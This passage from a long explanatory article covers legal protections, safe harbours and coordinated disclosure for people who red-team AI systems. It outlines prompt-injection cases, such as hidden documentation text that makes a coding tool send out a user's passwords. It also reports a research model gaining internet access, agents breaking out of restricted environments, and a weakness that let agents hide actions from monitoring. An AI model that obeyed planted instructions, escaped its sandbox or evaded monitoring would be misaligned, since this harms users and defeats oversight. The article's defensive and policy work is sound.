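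The supporters lost mainly because they had too little evidence. They cited a jailbreak study that had left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot out of its main experiment because repeated attempts led to suspensions. This showed that suspensions got in the way of research, but not that anyone had feared a copyright claim. The Office noted that other teams had published jailbreaks of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without any reported trouble. It also noted that Southen had finished his project, and that Longpre and colleagues gave no source for their statement that bans cost researchers hundreds of dollars. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that, in the same round, the Register accepted that the law was harming people who worked on the software in commercial kitchen equipment, because they had given enough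 evidence of the harm.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announced on 28 October that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces opposition and needs fresh evidence. The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters must submit their first evidence by 7 December 2026. The 2024 case for an AI exemption lacked an example of a researcher who gave up a specific test because of section 1201, and anyone who asks again will need one.

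### Material that nobody may possess

The student's assistant also generates images, and she might want to test whether it will produce sexual images of children. If it does, she has created material that is a crime to make or possess in many countries, and good intentions may not be a defence. She can't safely keep the image as proof or attach it to a report. Longpre and colleagues warn that just asking a model for certain content can be illegal in some places, particularly with image and video generators.

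Ordinary security research rarely raises this problem. A hacker who finds a way into a database can stop at the first record, delete her copy and describe what she saw. In this kind of testing, even the first successful result is illegal to possess. The Justice Department's 2022 policy concerns charges for accessing a computer, so it doesn't excuse that possession.

Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidelines for testing models that can produce illegal content and, where appropriate, protect people who test responsibly, which they think may require legislation. Until a government provides that protection, a tester without legal authority should not run these tests. She can test how the safeguards handle lawful requests, but the results are weaker evidence because a filter may treat illegal requests differently.

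### What can a company promise?

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that developers make two promises to people who research in good faith and follow published disclosure rules. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue them and to waive any terms of service that would forbid the research. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and to restore any suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to stay within scope, leave other people's data alone and keep a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Both promises would cover research into any behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, including hateful or misleading answers.

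| Risk to the tester | Who can act | Can the company's promise remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the terms of service | The company | Yes, if it waives the terms |
| Loss of the account | The company | Yes, if the promise covers accounts |
| Lawsuit under the anti-hacking law | Anyone whose computer she affected | Only for the company's own claims |
| Criminal charge for hacking | Prosecutors | No, but permission makes the charge harder to prove |
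| Claim under section 1201 | Copyright owners, and prosecutors in some commercial cases | Only for the company's own claims |
| Charge for illegal material | Prosecutors | No |

A company's promise not to complain about a researcher can't bind prosecutors, because a crime is an offence against the state. But hacking laws punish access without permission, and the company can give that permission. If it declares in advance that it considers her research authorised, a prosecutor has to argue that she broke into a system whose owner had let her in. The declaration therefore protects her more than the promise does, but only on systems the company has the right to let her access.

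The student's assistant might use one company's model, another's servers and a third's email service. If her test email reaches the email provider's systems, the assistant's developer can't consent on behalf of the provider, or of a customer whose messages she sees. Under the promise that Longpre and colleagues drafted, if somebody else sues the researcher, the company only has to make it known that the research was in good faith.

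Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI (about 32 of 48) and in 18% of the others (about 22 of 120). Only about a fifth of the 264 companies in their sample offered any safe harbour. Policies that mention AI are also fuller in most other respects and much more likely to list the products in scope, while some of the others are little more than an email address. The difference in safe harbours therefore doesn't show that worries about AI led companies to protect researchers.

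A safe harbour does not necessarily cover AI research, even when the policy it belongs to mentions AI. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that existing safe harbours were mostly limited to conventional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI was an exception. After seeing a draft of their proposal, it extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the researchers thought the wording left some doubt about what it protected.

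The detailed terms can also undo much of the promise. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, even when her findings had embarrassed the company. IBM (2025) defines good faith in nearly the same words as the Justice Department, which asks researchers to avoid harm to individuals or the public, but IBM also asks them to avoid harm to the company itself. IBM presumably means damage to its systems, but a researcher whose findings might lose it a customer would want IBM to confirm that in writing.

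Of the company policies that didn't mention AI, 36% told researchers to comply with the law, and three-quarters of those named no particular law. Piao and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "all applicable laws and regulations" is little help to a hacker. She would need a lawyer to find out what she had agreed to.

### How would a company tell a researcher from a criminal?

Developers forbid jailbreaks because some people want the harmful answers themselves. A student and a criminal may type the same words, so a promise to protect one could also protect the other. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell the two apart without placing a notable burden on the developer.

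For lawsuits, they reply that nobody has to sort people in advance, because the promise depends on how a person behaved. Anyone who relies on it must be able to show afterwards that she followed the rules, which somebody who sold the jailbreak or used it to steal data couldn't do. This answer is convincing because the company keeps all its power to pursue criminals, whom the terms of service probably didn't deter anyway.

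Account suspensions are harder to deal with, because a company may have to decide within minutes, without a hearing, whether to block somebody. The group offers two solutions. A university, charity or government research programme could approve researchers beforehand, give them access under its own credentials and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could keep suspending accounts but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with an independent reviewer.

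Approving researchers in advance and letting them appeal suspensions both have drawbacks. Advance approval could fail if developers accept only a few friendly partners, a danger that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. It would also suit academics better than independent hackers, who may have no institution to vouch for them. Appeals are open to everybody and let the company stop a dangerous session at once, but a researcher loses her account until somebody rules on the appeal.

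Neither solution makes a model's answers less dangerous. The most dangerous tests justify requiring individual approval, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their biology bounties. But a developer could safely protect anyone with an ordinary account who tests for biased career advice.

Three members of the group took the idea to policymakers that June. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. They noted that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but doesn't yet do the same for AI safety research.

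### HackerOne's ready-made promise

In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any company can adopt. It covers work that older safe harbours may leave out, such as probing a model's behaviour or bypassing its safety measures. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the new safe harbour builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for security research.

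HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies and researchers, addresses several of the complaints from 2024. It says a company shouldn't decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to the security field's established practices. The company also can't withdraw the protection because of a later quarrel. The guide says signing up can benefit companies too. Some privacy laws treat authorised access differently from a break-in, so a clear promise may help a company argue that a researcher's test wasn't a reportable data breach.

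However, companies have to opt in to the AI promise, which HackerOne marks as recommended, while the older one is on by default for every new programme. Adopting the AI promise also doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can display the badge and still exclude its chatbot from the programme.

No public list has appeared of organisations that have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne names the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the US Postal Service as examples of organisations that offer safe harbour in general, but it names none that have adopted the AI version. A researcher has to look for the badge on each programme's page. HackerOne could easily publish how many programmes have the badge and how many of those put an AI product in scope. The text is good, but without those figures the launch doesn't show that testers are any safer.

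### Secrecy, nationality and careers

Even a tester with full permission may be barred from some programmes or from publishing what she finds. Piao and colleagues found restrictions on who could take part in 38% of the policies that mentioned AI and 28% of the others. Some policies excluded people from certain countries or people subject to export controls. A company may have no choice when the law forbids it to pay someone, but it could still accept that person's report without paying and use it to fix the flaw.

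Informal barriers have a similar effect. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI helps when applying to its access programmes. Applicants without connections may get no reply. The group suggests that some companies have too few staff to read the applications. If so, a fixed deadline and a short reason for each rejection would help more than a new policy on fairness.

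Rules on publication affect academics and hackers differently. Just over half of the policies that Piao and colleagues collected contained guidelines on disclosure. A doctoral student with a conference deadline can plan around a 90-day delay, though it is a nuisance. Anthropic's biology bounty is a bigger problem for her because its terms may never let her publish, so she could earn the top reward and be unable to use the work in her thesis. A bounty hunter may gladly accept the same terms, but she can't show the work to her next client.

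These rules therefore influence who tests which systems. People who need publications tend to study open models or public products, where they earn no bounty and risk a ban. Those who need money choose programs that pay, and their best findings may stay confidential within one company. A company could attract both groups by agreeing at the start on a date when participants may describe the general weakness and how they measured it, while keeping the working attack secret for longer.

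Some useful work helps neither a hacker's career nor a researcher's. After a developer announces a fix, somebody should check whether small variations of the attack still succeed. The hacker has already collected her bounty and won't get another if the fix holds. The researcher would be repeating a known result, which journals and conferences seldom reward. A month of careful testing that finds no way past a filter also goes unrewarded, although customers would like to know about it. Developers could pay for this work by the hour, as they already pay security contractors, and let the testers publish whatever they find.

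## How does a report reach everyone who needs it?

A report about an AI weakness often reaches only one of the companies that need it. A tester usually tells the developer whose product she was using, and that developer has little commercial reason to warn its competitors. Yet the same attack may work on the competitors' models and on products built on them. Software companies have long handled shared flaws through coordination centres, common reference numbers and public databases. These systems help with AI too, but they rely on assumptions about software that don't always hold for models.

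### One weakness, many inboxes

At the end of June 2026, the security firm LayerX disclosed a way to get AI-powered web browsers to drop their safeguards. The method worked on browsers from different companies, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Knight (2026) reports in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* that, according to LayerX, the companies have since fixed the problem.

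Rival models can share a weakness even if they share no code. In Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, attacks that beat the most resistant model also worked on each of the other models at least 44% of the time.

Products from different companies can also share a component, such as the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around the protocol, and bypassed security checks in a program from Amazon Web Services. The firm didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic can't repair other companies' programs, so each company has to hear about the flaws in its own software.

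A company that builds on somebody else's model may receive a report it can't act on. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) reports that customers of Cobalt, a firm that sells penetration tests, had resolved only 38.4% of the serious findings in their AI products, the lowest rate for any type of system Cobalt tests. One reason was that the repair often depends on the model's supplier.

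Testers have to do most of the work of notifying organisations about a flaw. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more of filling in forms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a presentation on outside testing, asks developers to set up disclosure programmes that coordinate the response to flaws affecting many models.

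### How software companies coordinate

Suppose a hacker finds a vulnerability in code that 40 companies have copied into their products. She can report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff check the report, work out which companies are affected, warn them privately and try to agree on a publication date.

The vulnerability also gets a CVE identifier, so everyone can tell they are discussing the same problem. MITRE, a non-profit, manages the system and settles disputes, while other authorised organisations issue identifiers for products in their own area. The US standards agency, NIST, then adds the entry to its National Vulnerability Database. Other databases and automatic warning services use this database, so a company can learn that it uses the faulty code without hearing from the hacker.

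CVE identifiers work best for products with numbered versions. An administrator looks up the identifier, checks which version she has and installs a newer one. But most commercial models run on their developers' own computers, so customers have nothing to install. The developer may change a model without telling them, and outsiders may then be unable to reproduce the flaw. An entry also can't always name a version that is fully fixed.

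Longpre and colleagues state that only two CVEs relate to machine learning. The software around models has received many more, so they must be using a narrow definition, perhaps one limited to weaknesses in models themselves.

A coordination centre can search for products that contain a faulty piece of code, but to find out which models are vulnerable to a given attack, somebody has to try it on each one. Carnegie Mellon has a separate response team for AI security, but many AI researchers don't know that such help exists. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less aware than software security experts of CERT/CC, MITRE and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

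Some databases are specific to AI. The AI Incident Database collects press reports of harm, and the AI Vulnerability Database catalogues flaws that people submit. In October 2024, MITRE opened a scheme for companies to share incidents securely. MITRE's Christina Liaghati told IT Brew that defenders needed more data on real attacks (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024). Such collections help researchers spot patterns, but they don't oblige anyone to fix the flaws they list.

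Cattell and colleagues wanted to adapt the whole arrangement under the name "coordinated flaw disclosure". They tried out the statements of intent and the appeals panel at DEF CON. An early version of their paper, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), also proposes "Common Flaws and Exposures", a counterpart to CVE for flaws in models. A shared number would let two developers recognise that they had received the same report. Somebody would still have to decide when two failures are the same, which is hard if two models leak a file in response to the same email, but for different reasons.

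### Twelve forms

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI problems. In the table, a range means some questions appear only after certain answers. The last column shows whether an organisation has a process for sharing reports and coordinating disclosure, but not how often it uses that process.

| System | What it accepts | Fields | Anonymous reports | Sharing process |
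|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 28–45 | No | Yes |
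| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 13–19 | No | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Flaws and incidents of any kind | 19 | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC, an independent repository | Flaws and incidents of any kind | 10 | No | No |
| OECD framework, not yet a public form | Flaws and incidents of any kind | 29 | No | Yes |

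Eight of the 12 have a sharing process, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this on their forms.

The group consulted 49 experts between June and August 2025, including 14 academics and nine people who worked for AI developers. Most of the 32 organisations involved were North American or European. People who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem.

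### From the first question to the recipient

The group's solution is FLARE-AI, an open-source website that turns one set of answers into a report for many recipients. A tester who has made an email assistant leak a file first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If she answers yes to the third, the site stops the report and directs her to the proper authorities.

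The first two answers determine which kind of report she files. Nobody has been hurt, but an attacker could use the hidden email, so she files a vulnerability report. If a real attacker had already stolen a file, she would file a security incident report. The form has separate routes for harm that happened without an attacker and for dangers that could cause harm without one.

She then identifies the assistant and, if she knows it, the underlying model. She must fill in only six fields but can fill in up to 30. She can describe how to repeat the attack, attach evidence, describe her publication plans and rate the harm to one person separately from the harm to society. Separate ratings help with flaws such as subtle misinformation, which may hardly affect one user but do serious damage across millions.

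The site converts her answers into a structured file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the products she named, and she decides who gets the report. She can also download the file and send it herself. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, so an attacker can't break into one to find unfixed weaknesses.

Delivery is still unfinished. When the site opened on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and said it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For everyone else, it produced the file and a list of suggested recipients. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* names one working connection, to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. CERT/CC's staff will review the reports they receive and, if warranted, contact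 affected companies and issue CVE identifiers.

Longpre and colleagues write that several of the organisations they worked with have committed to connect to FLARE-AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on the design, but the launch announcement doesn't say that any of them will accept reports through it. No one has measured whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner, and Longpre's group leaves that for later research.

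Rumman Chowdhury told Knight that such schemes have to cope with a flood of reports, many of them minor, and need the backing of credible organisations. The flood is a serious risk because a form that sends reports to a dozen companies can send them bad ones too. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog checked 55 CVEs from a single online repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake flaws still reached the US government's database, where one received the maximum severity score of 10. A coordinator therefore has to test each report before forwarding it, and staff time will limit how many it can handle.

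The US government may supply some of the authority. Three members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June, after consulting members of the FLARE-AI group. A replacement text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme and create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. It defines a flaw in almost the same words as Longpre and colleagues, so biased answers would count even if nobody intended harm. But developers would not be required to report or fix flaws.

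A separate executive order, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 5 June, is narrower. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the Treasury must create a clearinghouse to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. That description would include a coding tool's failure to check permissions but not a chatbot's tendency to give women worse career advice.

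### One flaw in three products

Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in a software project's documentation, and a coding tool that reads it sends the user's passwords to an outside address. Company B makes the tool, which runs on company A's model. The researcher then finds that a competing model from company C also follows the instruction. She has used only her own accounts and made-up passwords.

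Before she reports anything, she should read all three companies' rules. Some programmes, including Anthropic's security bounty, ask finders to tell nobody else until the company agrees. If she accepted such terms from A, she might be unable to warn C. She could avoid this by contacting CERT/CC first, or by getting A's written permission to tell the other affected companies.

No law or standard sets a timetable for a case like this. The one below uses the customary 90 days.

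| When | Who is told | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Company B | The working attack and her results with the coding tool |
| Day 0 | Company A | The working attack and her results with the model outside B's tool |
| Day 0 | Company C | The working attack and her results with C's model |
| Day 0 | CERT/CC | The full report and a list of the companies she has told |
| First two weeks | Other makers of coding tools based on A's or C's model | A description of the danger and a temporary protection, without the hidden text |
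| When B has a fix | B's customers | A short notice with a CVE identifier and the version to install |
| Day 90 | The public | The kind of weakness, the affected products and the success rates before and after repair |
| After further tests | Other researchers, then possibly the public | The working attack, if current models resist it |

B can probably protect people first. It could make the tool ask the user before sending data to a new address, which would take far less time than retraining a model. A has to improve the model for its other customers, and it also has to tell them about the problem because the researcher doesn't know who they are. C needs the researcher's results on C's own model, since a success rate measured on A's model is a poor guide to the rate on C's. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about a model's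 outputs include how often the failure occurs for relevant prompts.

If B has its fix after 10 days and C needs 60, B should release its fix at once and keep its notice brief. Waiting so that all the companies can publish together would expose B's customers for another 50 days. An attacker who studies B's update will learn that the tool now asks permission, which reveals little about the text that fools C's model.

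The CVE identifier suits B's tool because customers install numbered versions of it. For a model that runs on A's computers, a useful notice would give the model's name, the date of the change and the attack's success rate before and after. If criminals are already stealing passwords this way, the companies should warn customers immediately, even if that is before the agreed date. If C never replies, the researcher can still publish her measurements on day 90 and hold back the attack.

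### Weaknesses in open-source AI software

The existing system ought to work well for open-source software, which has versions and users who can install updates. Many of the software's weaknesses are also familiar. *Langflow flaw* (Sandle, 2026) describes one in a popular tool for building applications on language models. The tool's upload function let an attacker write files anywhere on the target system.

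The bounty platform huntr pays both the people who find vulnerabilities and the maintainers who fix them. In 2025, Ayala and Garcia presented a collection of 6,427 huntr reports in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*. Huntr now specialises in open-source AI projects, but the collection includes reports on ordinary software from its earlier years.

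The most common weakness in the AI projects, at 11.3%, was path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Poor access control was second, at 7.6%. Someone can find either weakness without knowing any machine learning.

Of the AI vulnerabilities that had a CVE identifier, 44.4% were missing from the National Vulnerability Database. A company that relies on the database for warnings would miss those. Ayala and Garcia partly blame the growing number of vulnerabilities and NIST, which stopped processing new entries for a time in 2024. This problem is not specific to AI models. It also weakens the case for giving NIST a second database to run, unless Congress pays for the staff.

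Reviews of the AI reports took 85.7 days on average, longer than for ordinary software. Of the AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating, 49.5% remained unfixed after disclosure, so attackers could read about weaknesses that had no fix. Ayala and Garcia's text implies that the unfixed share for ordinary software was 0.3%, although their poster gives 0.03%.

That contrast probably overstates the difference between the two kinds of software. The reports on ordinary software date from September 2021 to September 2023 and those on AI software from then until February 2025, so maintainers had longer to act on the older ones. Huntr also changed owners in 2023, and the new owner may have published reports under different conditions. The results are also preliminary. Even so, leaving half of the disclosed vulnerabilities unrepaired is serious.

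### How far should a working attack travel?

Each recipient of a report may be able to repair or block the weakness, but could also leak it. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the report, and the leaks are independent, sending it to 12 organisations creates an 11% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99^12). With 40 organisations, the chance is 33%. The true probability of a leak is unknown, but the calculation supports sending the full attack only to those who need it for a repair. FLARE-AI is designed to do this. It gives developers the technical details and gives incident databases only public information.

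Secrecy also has drawbacks. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports figures from the security firm VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited, about 23% were first confirmed to have been attacked on or before the day of disclosure. In most of these cases, waiting longer to publish would not have protected anyone, but an earlier private warning might have. The median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier.

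Most vulnerabilities are never exploited. VulnCheck identified 1,061 that were discovered with the help of AI and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the usual rate. Some attacks escape notice, so the true share must be higher. These figures are a poor guide to jailbreaks, because anybody can paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot, while exploiting a software bug often takes skill. A general description of a jailbreak is therefore much safer to publish than its text.

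Publication may also put pressure on slow companies. Alt Security told Matthews that all five vulnerabilities it had publicly identified had fixes, while many of the dozens it had reported privately still had none. Publicity may have sped up the repairs, or the firm may have chosen to publish those five because their fixes were ready.

The decision also depends on whether the developer can update every copy of the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can update it for all its customers at once, and publishing the attack after that puts them at little risk. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies will stay vulnerable for as long as people use them, so a tester may have good reason to withhold a dangerous attack well beyond 90 days.

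## Do these programmes make AI systems more secure?

Testing programmes get weaknesses fixed, some of them serious. It is much less certain how many attacks the fixes prevent, because attacks that didn't happen are hard to count. Organisations therefore tend to publish what they can count, such as reports received or money paid. AI has made those figures less informative, because a model can find thousands of possible software bugs in a day and write worthless reports just as fast.

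### From a report to a prevented attack

A report might not reveal a real weakness, the owner might not fix it if it does, and the fix might not stop an attack. A programme can do well at one of these stages and badly at the next.

Four programmes show how much the published figures vary. The security company Sophos describes its own bounty in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), by curl's founder Daniel Stenberg, gives the totals for curl, a data-transfer program that runs on most phones and computers. In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Help Net Security reports the results in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). A dash means the source gives no total.

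| Programme | Reports or possible bugs | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | 1,189 | 138 | 138 |
| Sophos bounty, since December 2017 | 7,091 | 1,343 | – |
| curl bounty, April 2019 to January 2026 | – | 87 | – |
| OpenAI's search of Linux, October 2026 | 2,308 | 1,724 reproduced, 948 of them exploitable | 61 after ten days |

None of the four gives a number for attacks prevented. OpenAI's total of 409 rewarded vulnerabilities in its own bounty counts confirmed weaknesses, and Google's record $17.1 million in rewards for 2025 measures what its programmes cost.

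People sometimes confuse writing a patch with fixing a flaw. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) counts all 948 as patched. The model had written a patch for each one, but Linux's maintainers had fixed only 61 when OpenAI's ten-day project ended.

A fix also has to reach users. OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in the source code in February without knowing it was a security problem. They didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them, so users remained exposed until then. Old copies can also stay in use after a new release. Stenberg (2026) describes a large American power company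 that asked him to update a vulnerable copy of curl's code on its Windows computers. He couldn't, because another application had installed it and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

A fix prevents an attack only if attackers would otherwise have used the weakness. VulnCheck found that attackers used 1.3% of the vulnerabilities discovered with AI's help. At that rate, they would use about 12 of the 948 Linux weaknesses. The true number could well be higher, because somebody has already shown that these weaknesses can be exploited.

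Counting paid reports can overstate how much these programmes improve security, because some reports arrive after attackers have already used the vulnerability. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 for a report of a previously unknown vulnerability, then searched its records and found that attackers had used it before the report arrived. Sophos suspects, but can't prove, that the attackers and the person who reported it were connected.

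The curl project's exhausted maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg asks whether this pause gave attackers an advantage and answers, "We don't know yet, but it would surprise me." A month is probably too short to tell, and an attacker who benefited would have had no reason to announce it.

Indirect measures give a little evidence. Sophos tracks whether the reported flaws in its firewall become harder to exploit, and says they have. Developers can also use duplicate reports to estimate how many weaknesses remain. If two testers find n₁ and n₂ weaknesses and m of these are the same, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. For example, if they find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, the total is about 30. They have found 25 different weaknesses between them, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the testers searched independently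 and that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find. Two hackers who use the same AI model are not searching independently. They will find many of the same weaknesses, so the estimate will be too low.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that when companies or officials treat AI red teaming as an answer to every risk, it comes close to security theatre, which reassures people without making them much safer. They studied public accounts of six exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at DEF CON.

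All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, and none led a company to withhold its model. When a model was already public, companies often didn't give details of their fixes, and no standard required them to report whether a fix had helped. Outsiders therefore often couldn't tell whether a company had dealt with the risks its testers found. Only three of the six accounts shared examples of the harmful behaviour.

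Feffer and colleagues also doubt that the exercises covered the right subjects. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, so they returned to subjects where a harmful answer was easy to get and could leave harder ones untested. Because of conflicting interests, a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to do so.

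The release decisions are weak evidence for the charge, since a company can reasonably release a model after fixing what testers found. The missing detail about repairs is more damaging because readers cannot check whether those fixes were made. Feffer and colleagues used only public documents and acknowledge that companies may do more in private. They also found that, in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They therefore object mainly to what companies and officials claim for red teaming, and much less to the testing itself.

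In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause shows that an escape can interrupt training, but it doesn't show that a bad test result would have done the same.

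Repairs also remain hard to check. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses inside OpenAI in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards in use. As of 22 October, neither group had verified this.

### Testing the whole system

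Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red teaming is too narrow. Red teaming began in the military as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, but they say it has been reduced to looking for bad answers from finished models. They propose both "micro-level" red teaming, which tests the model, and "macro-level" red teaming, which examines the whole system through seven stages: initial idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

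A micro-level test of the email assistant would measure how often it obeys a hidden instruction. At the macro level, reviewers would ask before development began whether a tool for summarising email needs to be able to send it. Removing that ability could prevent more leaks than months of work on the model. Later, reviewers might ask who receives an alert when the assistant does something odd, and what happens to customers' stored messages when the company withdraws the product.

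Majumdar and colleagues also want companies to track each finding, rank it by risk, reduce the risk and check that the fix hasn't created a new problem. They consider red teaming without these steps to be for show, and Feffer and colleagues say something similar.

The two papers differ on scope, however. Feffer and colleagues worry that "red teaming" already means too many things, and the other paper's definition, which covers a system from first idea to retirement, makes the term broader still. A company could interview a few managers and claim to have red-teamed the whole system. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions offers some protection against this. To answer it, a company has to state before the exercise which version it will test, which threat it has in mind and how much risk it will accept, and afterwards who is responsible for the repair. A company could cover all seven stages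 and still answer those questions for each test.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent supports the case for testing whole systems. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team at first thought the two vulnerabilities it found were useless to an attacker, because other parts of the product blocked them. The attack worked only when the team also hijacked the agent, and then it succeeded about half the time.

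### Why one fix may not be enough

OpenAI patched those two vulnerabilities within one business day. This is a documented fix, but its speed doesn't show how effective it was. To measure that, testers should repeat the original attack and then try to adapt it.

Reflection measured how often attacks succeeded before and after it added a policy to Beam's instructions. The policy cut the success rate of one fixed message to about a tenth, but Shade, which adapts its attacks, still succeeded in most of the scenarios it tried.

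A demonstrated attack is one of a class of inputs that all have the same effect. Suppose 1,000 variations of a hostile email can make an assistant leak a file, and a new filter stops 990 of them. The developer can truthfully report that the filter stops 99% of known attacks, but an attacker can still use any of the other ten to make the assistant leak the file.

Fixes to ordinary software can also need further testing. On the evening of 4 May 2020, researchers from the German firm Code White reported a vulnerability in Sophos' firewall. Sophos reproduced it within 14 hours and began sending customers an automatic fix the same day. On 16 May the researchers reported a possible way around the fix. Five days later Sophos released a second one, which switched off the vulnerable feature for anyone who hadn't logged in. The first fix was worth having, but it might have stayed inadequate if the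 researchers had stopped when Sophos confirmed their report.

AI-written patches have the same problem. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) describes a test of such patches by researchers at 1Password, a password manager company. Of the patches, 49.3% left at least one existing attack route open, 20.1% fixed the original problem but changed how the application behaved, and 26% were clean. More than a third of the patches in the last two groups were fragile because they didn't fully address the underlying problem. The AI did much better when the researchers gave it proper background information.

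Weaknesses in a model are often harder to repair than weaknesses in a firewall. Feffer and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who extracted passages of training data from ChatGPT. A developer can respond by blocking the kind of request that caused the leak. This stops the published attack, but the model has still memorised the passages, and a different request may bring them out. Removing the cause would mean keeping private text out of the training data or training the model so that it memorises less. Both take much longer than adding a filter, so a sensible developer would add the filter first and describe it as temporary.

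### When models find the bugs

Most of the evidence on AI's ability to find bugs comes from ordinary software, but it matters for AI security because AI systems run on that software too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chained several weaknesses, including previously unknown vulnerabilities and passwords or keys that had leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

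OpenAI's search of Linux worked in stages:

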